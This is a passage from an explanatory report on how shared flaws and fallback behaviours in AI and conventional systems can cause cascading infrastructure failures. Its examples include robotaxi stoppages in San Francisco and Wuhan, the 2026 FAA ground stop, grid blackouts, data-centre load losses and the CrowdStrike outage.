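Plausible errors are especially likely on unusual days. Garg and colleagues argue that AI weather models underestimate record-breaking extremes, and that the error grows with the margin by which an event breaks the record. They tested this on events including the Pacific Northwest heatwave and the Texas freeze of 2021. If a model forecasts an ordinary hot day when the day will be the hottest on record, the forecast looks reasonable but could leave a grid without enough power for air conditioning. A second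 AI model may not reveal the problem, because it is likely to have the same bias.

Gorbett and colleagues studied how well consistency checks detect errors that models share. They gave models pairs of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a computer can detect this without knowing the correct answer. But a model that accepts only the false statement is consistent, so the check misses its error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their text answers.

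The danger also depends on how soon people notice an error. A grid's frequency starts to fall when supply runs short, so operators discover a bad demand forecast within a day. If a maintenance model wrongly rates worn transformers as healthy, nobody may notice for years, and several could then fail in the same heatwave.

### Lost skills and smaller crews

People can stop a cascade by taking over from a faulty system, but only if they still know how. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest task, dealing with abnormal situations, while taking away the everyday practice that would prepare them for it.

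Some recent evidence from medicine suggests that relying on narrow AI may weaken people's skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the decline. Control rooms differ from clinics, but the decline is worrying because these doctors were still examining patients regularly, whereas a grid operator might go years without scheduling power stations by hand.

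Reduced staffing can be a problem even if everyone keeps their skills. Suppose one crew covers 20 of the 401 towns from the earlier pump failure and needs two hours to restart a town's pumps by hand. A town whose controller fails on its own is without water for about two hours, but if a shared flaw stops the pumps in all 20 towns, the last one waits 40 hours, not counting travel. A crew in every town would restore them all in two hours. If the water companies had seen only isolated failures for years, they would have no reason to think the smaller workforce was inadequate.

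Operators may also hesitate to take over. Thapa and colleagues list automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output, among the reasons human control can fail. Trusting a system with a long record of good forecasts is usually reasonable, which is partly why it is hard to train people out of it.

### Two-way dependence

AI systems need electricity, cooling and communications. If the companies that supply these services also rely on AI, a failure can pass in both directions. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a McKinsey estimate that worldwide data-centre demand would grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts by 2030. AI could account for around 70% of data-centre capacity by then.

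Most of this growth comes from large general-purpose models, not from load forecasters, which need far less computing power. AI's total electricity use is therefore a poor guide to the risk from narrow AI, and where the software runs matters more. A forecasting program on a computer in the control room can run on the same batteries as the operators' screens. If the program runs in a distant data centre, the operators also depend on that centre's power supply and every communication link to it.

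Whether a lost connection leads to a cascade depends on what each system does without the other, as in the simulations by Korkali and colleagues. If a data centre goes offline, a utility that can use yesterday's forecast loses some accuracy, but one whose software stops scheduling power stations has a much bigger problem, especially if the data centre cannot restart until the grid does.

Data centres that all switch to their own generators at once can also disturb a grid by removing too much demand. Driverless taxis that stop when traffic lights lose power can delay repair crews.

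### AI as a damper of cascades

AI can also make cascades smaller, and a modest reduction in λ is very valuable when λ is close to 1. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 would cut the average cascade from 10 failures to 5.

Some of the clearest results from real grids come from conventional automation. Several US utilities have installed equipment that locates a fault on a local power line, isolates the damaged section and reroutes electricity around it. In 2014 the US Department of Energy reported that such equipment had reduced the number of customers who lost power in an outage by up to 45%, and the total time customers spent without power by up to 51%. These were the best results, and they concern local outages, not national blackouts. AI that reroutes power across a large transmission grid has a shorter record. In the Learning to Run a Power Network contests, organised by the French grid operator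 RTE, AI programs relieved overloads on a simulated grid by changing the connections at substations.

AI use has gone further in weather forecasting. Garg and colleagues note that the European weather centre ECMWF began regularly running an AI forecasting model in February 2025, and that AI models can match or beat physical models for forecasts several days ahead. A better storm forecast gives a utility time to position repair crews and reduce the load on exposed lines. This should lower both the number of initial failures and λ, although we can't tell from forecast accuracy alone how many outages the utility avoided.

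AI can also help find faults in the data that other systems use. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) describes how an AI weather model helped reveal wrong temperatures over Ethiopia in a dataset commonly used to train such models. The paper also reports a test of whether the model had learned to make forecasts for that area too warm. The forecasts did have a warm bias, but it was not unusually large for a region of that size. So a model may be able to expose errors in its own training data, at least when they are too rare for it to have learned to reproduce them.

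Several imperfect models can be safer than one even if they share some errors. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They used AI coding agents instead of human programmers, and 48 versions passed the initial tests. On a million random inputs, at least two versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. Yet when three versions voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the possible groups of three had no failures.

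A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right. This is compatible with the result from Ron and colleagues, who compared the vote with an average version rather than the best one. Voting is therefore most useful when an operator cannot tell in advance which model will be best, as is often the case on an unusual day.

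The climate comparison suggests that combining different kinds of model would be better than buying several similar ones. A physical model may be less accurate on most days, but its errors are less likely to match those of an AI model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explores another option, which is to train several accurate models on one dataset so that they rarely all fail on the same input.

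A protective system can also make a cascade worse. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI systems which protect neighbouring equipment may reinforce each other's actions. Suppose a power line is overloaded by 40 megawatts and the line next to it has room for 60. Two controllers detect the overload at the same time, and each moves 40 megawatts to the second line. Either transfer alone would have removed the overload, but together they overload the second line by 20 megawatts. More accurate controllers would do the same unless they could coordinate or had to act in turn.

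An AI damper could reduce the average cascade size while making very large cascades more likely. Suppose λ is 0.9 without AI. With AI, λ is 0.8 for 99% of initial faults and 0.99 for the other 1%, where the AI makes mistakes and the operators are out of practice. A branching process with Poisson-distributed failures gives the following results.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average cascade | 10 failures | About 6 failures |
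| Chance that a fault leads to at least 1,000 failures | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Time between such cascades, at 100 initial faults a year | About 1,000 years | About 60 years |

These values of λ are invented, and an AI system that failed less often or less badly could reduce both figures. But an operator who saw average cascades shrink by 40% would reasonably be pleased with the system, and several decades of records might contain no sign of the increased danger.

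## What have failures in road and air transport shown?

Robotaxis provide some of the first real cases in which many copies of one AI system had problems at the same time. In the best-documented case, in San Francisco in December 2025, AI helped to spread a failure that it had not caused. Two large aviation failures are a useful comparison because conventional equipment alone was enough to produce them.

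### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December, a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers, according to the utility PG&E, as reported in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. Traffic lights went dark, and human drivers and robotaxis had to cross junctions without them.

The robotaxi company Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post from the following week, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go, and waits for an answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages.

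Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides in driverless cars. Waymo reported that the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars remained stopped at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

A queue like this can grow quickly even if the service is only slightly understaffed. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 50 arrive, cars hardly wait. If 66 arrive, the backlog grows by six every minute, so after an hour 360 requests are waiting and a new one takes six minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented, because Waymo has declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car.

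A waiting car can also lengthen the queue by blocking the traffic behind it, which may include other robotaxis that then need help too. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis in the pictures from that night were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

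Poor communications may have added to the delay. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025), a Waymo spokesperson said that weak local connections had delayed some confirmations. The filing instead attributes the slow responses to the volume of requests. More staff would reduce delays caused by request volume, but not those caused by poor connections.

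City records show what the stopped cars did to everyone else. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also speaks for the police, fire and emergency management departments, describes three cases in which Waymo cars obstructed the fire department. Together with the other accounts, it gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:09 p.m. | The outage begins |
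| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the burning substation, where they have to move a Waymo car to make room for more crews |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation surge |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for another fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
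| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher who wants that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 p.m. | Reports of incidents with driverless cars reach their peak |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge, so the queue cannot explain every obstruction. The car also briefly created a feedback loop, because a car in the blacked-out city was hindering the crews at the source of the blackout. But the first crew had arrived within two minutes, and the filing does not suggest that the car prolonged the outage.

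Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that afternoon and evening. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March 2026 and said the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. The same overload therefore stopped the cars and made it harder to get them moved. The waits also tied up dispatchers who were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual, most of which had nothing to do with robotaxis.

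It is hard to say how much of the disruption Waymo caused, because the dark traffic signals would have led to jams even without robotaxis. SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven mentioned blocked public transport, and one vehicle was stuck for 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low, because staff were too busy to record everything, but it also acknowledges that the effects of the cars are difficult to separate from those of the outage.

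Waymo's own figures are larger but harder to interpret. It had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, or about two per car. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and some were due to ordinary traffic. Without the number for a normal Saturday, nobody outside the company can tell how many were extra. SFCTA reported that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars. Its figure of at least 63 manual retrievals fits the filing better.

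The clearest evidence that the cars themselves did harm is therefore the few cases in which a particular car held up an ambulance, a fire crew or a bus. In those cases the AI system passed on a failure that had begun elsewhere. The autonomous-vehicle safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started. This seems mostly right, although the system was designed to make a car wait for an answer. Waiting is a cautious choice for a single car, but when hundreds of cars depend on the same team, someone needs to have planned for all of them requesting help at once.

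The suspension did not clear the streets immediately, since reports peaked in the two hours after it. Some of the reported cars may have been standing there for a while, and others had to cross the same dark junctions to return to a depot.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This should shorten the queue, but people will check fewer of the cars' decisions. Whether that is safer depends on how often those checks caught mistakes, and Waymo's accounts do not include that figure.

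Regulators have asked questions about the event but largely left Waymo to explain the cause. In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff approved a large expansion of the service in August, after asking the company how it protects riders during major disruptions. San Diego's public transport operator had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco outage. Staff replied that the Department of Motor Vehicles was responsible for the cars' safety on public roads. Commissioner Baker's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) deals with exemptions, permits, airports and vehicle types, and lists no item on the blackout. The Department of Motor Vehicles told CBT News that it was discussing emergency response with the companies and drafting rules on remote operation.

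### Wuhan, March 2026

On 31 March 2026, roughly 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. Unlike in San Francisco, where the city around the cars failed first, the trouble seems to have begun inside the robotaxi system itself. Press accounts say that the cars lost contact with the cloud, the remote computers that support them, and entered their fallback state. An autonomous system enters this state when it cannot continue safely, and for these cars it meant stopping.

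Because so many cars stopped at once, a common cause is far more likely than separate breakdowns. A lost connection would explain why they stopped together, but the connection failure would still need an explanation.

Reports conflict on whether other vehicles ran into the stopped cars from behind. This matters because the fallback may have caused collisions as well as delays. A car that stops in its lane is a nuisance on a quiet street, but on a fast road the drivers behind it have a few seconds to notice that it has stopped. A four-month suspension followed the incident.

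If the press accounts are right, the cars stopped because their designers had programmed them to do so when they lost their connection. The AI's driving ability had little to do with the failure, and better recognition of pedestrians or traffic lights would not have helped. Cars that could reach the kerb on their own before stopping would have caused much less trouble, at least on roads with room at the side.

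Waymo had further stoppages in July and November 2026. Comparing such events requires knowing how many cars stopped and for how long, but at the March hearing Waymo declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic in San Francisco.

### The US ground stop of November 2026

The largest transport failure of this period started with a router and destabilised the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November 2026. The instability spread to 17 of the 22 centres that guide aircraft between airports, and the government stopped departures across the United States until 8:15 p.m. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) reported that it was the longest such halt since the attacks of September 2001.

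The FAA traced the instability to a flood of connection attempts, roughly 200 to 250 a second. That rate is low, but much of the equipment was old. Each attempt takes up some of a device's capacity, so a device that receives too many falls behind on its normal work. The attempts came from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, and a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered when L3Harris blocked both sites.

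This differs from most of the mathematical cascade models, in which a failed part does harm through its absence. In Motter and Lai's model, for instance, the dangerous event is the loss of a very busy node. El Dorado was a remote site that the network could do without, so it would have appeared harmless in a model that only deletes nodes. It did harm because it stayed connected, and removing it fixed the problem.

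Everyone involved agrees that messages overwhelmed the network, but they disagree about whose fault it was. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse when a telephone circuit changed from copper to fibre, and says that years of testing had not revealed it. Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee on 1 December that the cause was a faulty fibre line in El Dorado combined with a forced router installation. Chappell's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026), which covers the same hearing, reports that the contractor set off the stop by accident while trying to solve a network problem.

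The FAA identified the routers where the flooding began as products of Juniper, which is owned by Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). HPE told Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, that its device had worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it, and that another manufacturer makes the router for which L3Harris has requested new software.

These accounts may all be partly true. Two devices can each work as configured and still overwhelm a network when connected, which is close to what Perrow meant by interactive complexity. Testing each type of router separately might not reveal the problem. It remains unclear why a flood from two sites reached centres across the country and, as Hanson noted, the contractor's statement does not explain this.

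Both the officials and the contractor blame the routers for the failure, and based on the published evidence, AI neither caused it nor spread it. An AI planning tool had gone into wider use three days before the stop, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

Estimates of the damage vary because the sources count different things. The FAA reported about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the stop did not directly cause all of them. Burke put the cancellations at nearly 10,000. *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (Straits Times, 2026) reported more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days. That flight total is compatible with the FAA's if "disrupted" includes delays. *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026) reported nearly 20,000 cancellations and thousands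 of delays, which is harder to reconcile with the other figures. Each count also depends on how many days it covers and whether it subtracts the flights that airlines cancel in an ordinary week.

Most of the harm depended on how long it took to find the source. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, criticised L3Harris for being too slow to locate and contain the problem. The company has promised better monitoring, much as Waymo promised an alert for surges in requests. The FAA switched off the function involved on more than 60 other Juniper routers and stopped installing new ones. The same conditions might have existed elsewhere, so this was a sensible precaution against a common-cause failure.

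Similar mistakes can have very different consequences. In an earlier accident in 2009, a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris, misconfigured an FAA router, causing an outage that delayed 820 flights.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

A shared flaw can also ground aircraft before any failure spreads. On 28 November 2025, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the flight controls of its A320 family. A month earlier, a JetBlue A320 had suddenly lost altitude on a flight from Mexico to New Jersey. About 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet, needed a fix before they could carry passengers again. The flaw was in a conventional flight-control computer used by thousands of aircraft, and no AI was involved.

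The A320s shared a weakness but would not necessarily have failed together. Radiation would normally corrupt the data in one computer at a time, although a strong solar storm could expose many aircraft at once. In Wuhan, by contrast, every car that relied on the lost connection was affected immediately. But the A320s all needed repair at the same time. An airline that flies only this family has no other aircraft to use in the meantime, however many spares it keeps.

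The disruption was brief because the remedy was simple. On most of the aircraft, engineers reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, while some aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed to be fixed. A trained model would be as easy to replace if its owner had kept the previous version and knew that it lacked the fault. However, a flaw from the original training data might be present in every version.

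### From one stopped vehicle to hundreds

In each of these events, people or machines responded to uncertainty by stopping. A robotaxi waited for a response, the FAA kept flights on the ground, and Airbus had aircraft taken out of service until engineers corrected them. Stopping generally protects the people inside the vehicle, but how much it harms everyone else depends on how many vehicles stop.

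Suppose an ambulance has to drive along 20 of a city's 1,000 stretches of road. If one robotaxi has stopped on a random stretch, the chance that it is on the ambulance's route is 2%. If 100 have stopped at random, each on a different stretch, the chance that at least one is on the route is about 88%. These figures are only a rough guide, because ambulances can often drive around a stopped car and real stoppages cluster in particular districts. But they show why testing one car cannot establish that its fallback is safe for a fleet. A test that could establish this would have to include the roads, the remote staff and the hotline.

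Larger fleets and larger emergencies would make the problem worse. Koopman asked what would have happened if the San Francisco blackout had been an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. SFMTA had the same concern, because gas leaks after an earthquake can start fires, and damaged roads leave fire engines fewer ways to reach them. A 40-minute delay could then lead to many more deaths than on an ordinary day.

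Still, all of these events were far smaller than a global catastrophe. SFMTA attributed no deaths to the stopped cars in its filing. The ground stop affected 1.5 million passengers, who would each have had to lose about $6,700 for the total to reach $10 billion, a loss that Bostrom and Ćirković's book explicitly ruled out as too small. To reach $10 trillion, each would have had to lose $6.7 million. The interruptions were also short. Departures resumed the same evening, Waymo was carrying passengers again the next day in most of San Francisco, and airlines had nearly all of their A320s back within the week.

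## What have failures in power grids and shared software shown?

Blackouts and software outages have affected far more people than stalled robotaxis have. Investigators have not found that an AI system started any of the failures below, but AI systems can have the same weaknesses, such as alarms that stop working unnoticed or thousands of devices with the same settings. After a run of outages in November 2026, officials suggested that AI can contribute to an outage without failing itself.

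### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, the power went out across parts of eight US states and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that about 50 million people lived in the affected area, which lost 61,800 megawatts of load. Some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

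The trouble began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. A program in its control room compared readings from the grid with set limits and raised an alarm when a reading fell outside them. At 2:14 p.m. the program stalled and stopped issuing alarms, with no sign that it had stopped. Engineers later traced the stall to a race condition, a flaw in which two processes change the same data at the same time and corrupt it. Unprocessed readings piled up until the program's server failed at 2:41. A backup server took over with the same stalled program and backlog, and failed 13 minutes later.

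| Time (p.m.) | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 2:14 | Lines around Cleveland are working | The alarm program stalls |
| 2:27 | A major line trips and reconnects itself | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones about it, but the operators find no sign of a problem |
| 3:05 | A line sags into a tree and trips at 44% of its capacity | No alarm |
| 3:32 | Another line does the same at 88% | No alarm |
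| 3:41 | Another does the same at 93% | The operators begin to realise that their computers are at fault |
| 4:06 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line trips | The operators can no longer stop the cascade |

The operators missed the line failures because they took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. Several callers reported problems on the grid, but the reports did not match the operators' screens. FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted the failed servers but did not tell the operators about the failure or check with them that the alarms were working. The regional coordinator should have noticed the trouble independently, but one of its analysts had switched off a monitoring tool's automatic updates to fix an error and forgotten to switch them back on.

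Each lost line pushed more current onto the others. The Sammis–Star line tripped because its protective relay registered the heavy current and low voltage as a short circuit. Power then surged along other routes around Lake Erie, and within about seven minutes more than 500 generating units had shut down. Investigators estimated that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 would have prevented the wider blackout. That is about 2% of the load the region eventually lost.

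The software fault was only part of the cause. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) named four groups of causes: poor understanding of the system, poor awareness of its condition, poor tree trimming, and poor diagnostic support from the regional coordinators. If the trees had been trimmed, the alarm program's failure probably would not have led to a blackout, even if it had lasted all afternoon.

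The alarm program was ordinary software, but a trained model that monitors a grid for unusual patterns could stall too. A regular test signal would reveal the stall, because a stalled program would not respond. The test would be less useful for a model that keeps running and detects the test signal but misses a kind of fault it has never encountered.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

FirstEnergy's operators had almost two hours between the alarm failure and the loss of Sammis–Star. On 28 April 2025, operators in Spain had less than half a minute between the first major loss of generation and the grid's separation from the rest of Europe. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation in Granada at 12:32:57, 727 in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 more across five provinces a second later. By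 12:33:19 the peninsula's grid was falling out of step with the rest of the continental grid, and at 12:33:21 its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.

The three losses add up to 2,010 megawatts. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load in the blackout, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, so losing generation equal to about 8% of that load was enough to bring down the rest.

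These plants disconnected because the voltage was too high. Voltage depends on reactive power, which is power that moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines raise the voltage by producing reactive power, while many power stations and devices called shunt reactors lower it by absorbing reactive power. When a plant that has been absorbing reactive power disconnects, the voltage rises at neighbouring plants. If the voltage reaches their limit, they disconnect too, which raises it further.

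ENTSO-E's panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts, which left little margin before plants disconnected. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts. Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not respond when the voltage rose. Some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have. Operators had also calmed earlier oscillations, or swings in power flow, by reducing the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. They switched the shunt reactors by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected.

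Automatic defences then cut off customers, as they are designed to do when generation falls short. Cutting them off could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage, because lower demand leaves the lines even more lightly loaded.

The blackout spread to other services at different speeds. Trains and traffic lights stopped at once, and rescuers had to evacuate about 35,000 rail passengers. Hospitals switched to generators. Phone masts had backup batteries, so communications got worse over the afternoon as the batteries ran down. The network company Cloudflare measured Portuguese internet traffic at about half its usual level just after the blackout and about a tenth five hours later.

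By 3:30 p.m., Spanish engineers had eight separate areas running, each built around power stations that can start without outside electricity, the trade publication Power Peak Digest reported. Some early attempts to start such stations failed. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully back at 12:22 a.m., roughly 12 hours after the collapse, and the Spanish one at 4 a.m., after roughly 15 and a half hours, although many customers had power much earlier.

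The panel attributes the blackout to equipment, settings and operating rules, and names no AI system as a cause. ENTSO-E describes it as the first blackout of its kind, so an AI controller trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no examples of a collapse from high voltage and might have learned that cutting off customers helps. Engineers could have added simulated examples, but only if they had thought of this kind of failure. Faster control of the reactors might have helped, since over 40% of their capacity was still unused, but conventional automation could provide that.

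### Data centres in Virginia, 2024–2026

A sudden loss of demand can also endanger a grid. If customers stop using 1,500 megawatts, power stations briefly keep producing it, and the surplus speeds up their generators and raises the grid's frequency. The voltage also rises because the lines carry less power. If either goes too high, power stations disconnect to protect their equipment, which can turn the surplus into a shortage. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes a comparison of such a loss to a large nuclear plant coming online without warning.

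This happened on a modest scale on 10 July 2024 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains that a device protecting a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed, causing a short circuit. Equipment on the line disconnected the line and then tried several times to reconnect it, as it would after a brief fault such as a lightning strike. Because this fault was permanent, each attempt caused another dip in the local voltage. There were six dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds.

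Data centres normally switch to batteries during a voltage dip and return to the grid when the voltage recovers. But many also count the dips, and after three in one minute, a typical setting moves the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. In this incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and data centres drawing about 1,260 megawatts disconnected together and stayed off the grid for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres.

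The grid coped well. Its frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and returned to normal in about four minutes, and operators switched off some equipment that had been supporting the voltage. But operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, not for the loss of so much demand.

According to the times in NERC's review, no minute contained more than four of the six dips. A site set to disconnect after five dips in a minute would therefore have stayed on the grid, apart from brief switches to its batteries. If sites had used a mixture of settings, fewer of them would have left at the same moment. With a higher limit, though, a data centre stays connected through more dips, which can disturb cooling equipment and drain batteries it might need in a real blackout.

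PJM, the regional grid operator, puts a similar loss in February 2025 at about 1,500 megawatts, although NERC's chief engineer put it at 1,800. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts moved to backup power after a fault on one 230-kilovolt line, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). This was the largest such transfer PJM had experienced, two and a half times the size of the one in 2024. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30. Emanuel Bernabeu, the chair of PJM's operating committee, said that the line's protection had cleared the fault normally and that the data centres were disconnecting too early.

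NERC had been warning about this since January 2025, when its review advised grid operators to study how much load a fault could remove and to agree with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect. *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) said NERC's next steps included raising awareness of the "3 strikes you're out" setting, a task force, and a decision on whether it needed new standards. In January 2026, NERC announced another review, about similar behaviour at cryptocurrency mines (NERC, 2026). The July event shows that these efforts had not yet solved the problem in Virginia.

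AI contributed to this by increasing the demand for data centres. The equipment that disconnected them followed simple rules, and many of the computers inside were probably doing work unrelated to AI. Each data centre successfully protected its own computers, and as Power Magazine points out, the resulting trouble on the grid does not appear as a problem in a data centre's own records. The owner would therefore have little reason to change the equipment's settings unless the grid operator complained. The same thing could happen with AI systems that have a cautious fallback state. For example, a robotaxi that waits safely for instructions does not register the ambulance behind it.

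### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, nine days after the first Virginia event, the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers by mistake. Its software looks for signs of an attack on customers' machines. At 04:09 UTC, the company sent Windows computers a small file of new detection rules, and those that loaded the file crashed.

CrowdStrike's later analysis traced the crash to a mismatch between the new rules, which referred to 21 pieces of information, and the program on each computer, which supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer. The mismatch had caused no trouble for months because earlier rules accepted any value for the last item, so the program never looked it up. CrowdStrike's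 tests had used rules of that kind, and a faulty automatic checker approved the new file.

The CrowdStrike outage was an unusually clear example of a common-cause failure, because the same faulty file crashed every affected computer and no crashed computer caused another to crash. Computers that were switched off during the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file did not crash. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows machines crashed, but they included many in airports, banks and hospitals.

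Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Many crashed every time they started, before they could download a fix, so staff had to delete the file from them one at a time. For encrypted computers, staff also needed a recovery key, which was sometimes stored on another computer that had crashed.

The airline Delta had one of the worst cascades that followed. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while most of its rivals recovered much sooner. Even after its computers restarted, the system that matches crews with aircraft could not keep up with the number of changes. Removing the faulty file that started the cascade did not solve the problem, because cancelled flights had left pilots and cabin crew in the wrong cities, which led to more cancellations.

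Hospitals postponed operations and went back to paper records. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption in internet-connected services at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined, or about a third. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 dealt directly with patient care. This method can detect a service that stops responding but cannot measure how much harm patients suffered.

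CrowdStrike's product does contain machine-learning models, but the file held conventional rules, so this was an ordinary software failure. The most relevant part for AI is how the file reached customers. Many cautious customers had chosen to run an older version of the program so that others would discover any bugs first. That choice covered the program's code but not the rules, which CrowdStrike treated as data and sent to everyone. A trained model is largely a file of numbers, so a company could easily treat it as data too and exempt it from the checks it applies to code.

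A faulty model might also be harder to notice than a faulty software update. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that something was wrong because their screens turned blue. A demand forecast that is less accurate on hot evenings would not set off an alarm, so a trial with a few customers would reveal the fault only if it included some hot evenings.

### The outages of November 2026

In one week of November 2026, Microsoft's office services, the FAA's network, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages. Many people suspected an attack or a shared fault. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and associated with maintenance and technical changes (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). At the same hearing, the FBI's deputy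 director said there was no sign of malicious activity in any of them (Matishak, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, 2026).

Microsoft's outage is the best documented. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to the consultancy site 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), and it reached 74 countries. In its final report, Microsoft (2026) blames a dormant defect in the Windows servers that direct email traffic. Planned maintenance had reduced their capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to them, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the servers would normally have handled these conditions together, but the defect made them stop responding under the extra load. The service then automatically moved their traffic to other servers.

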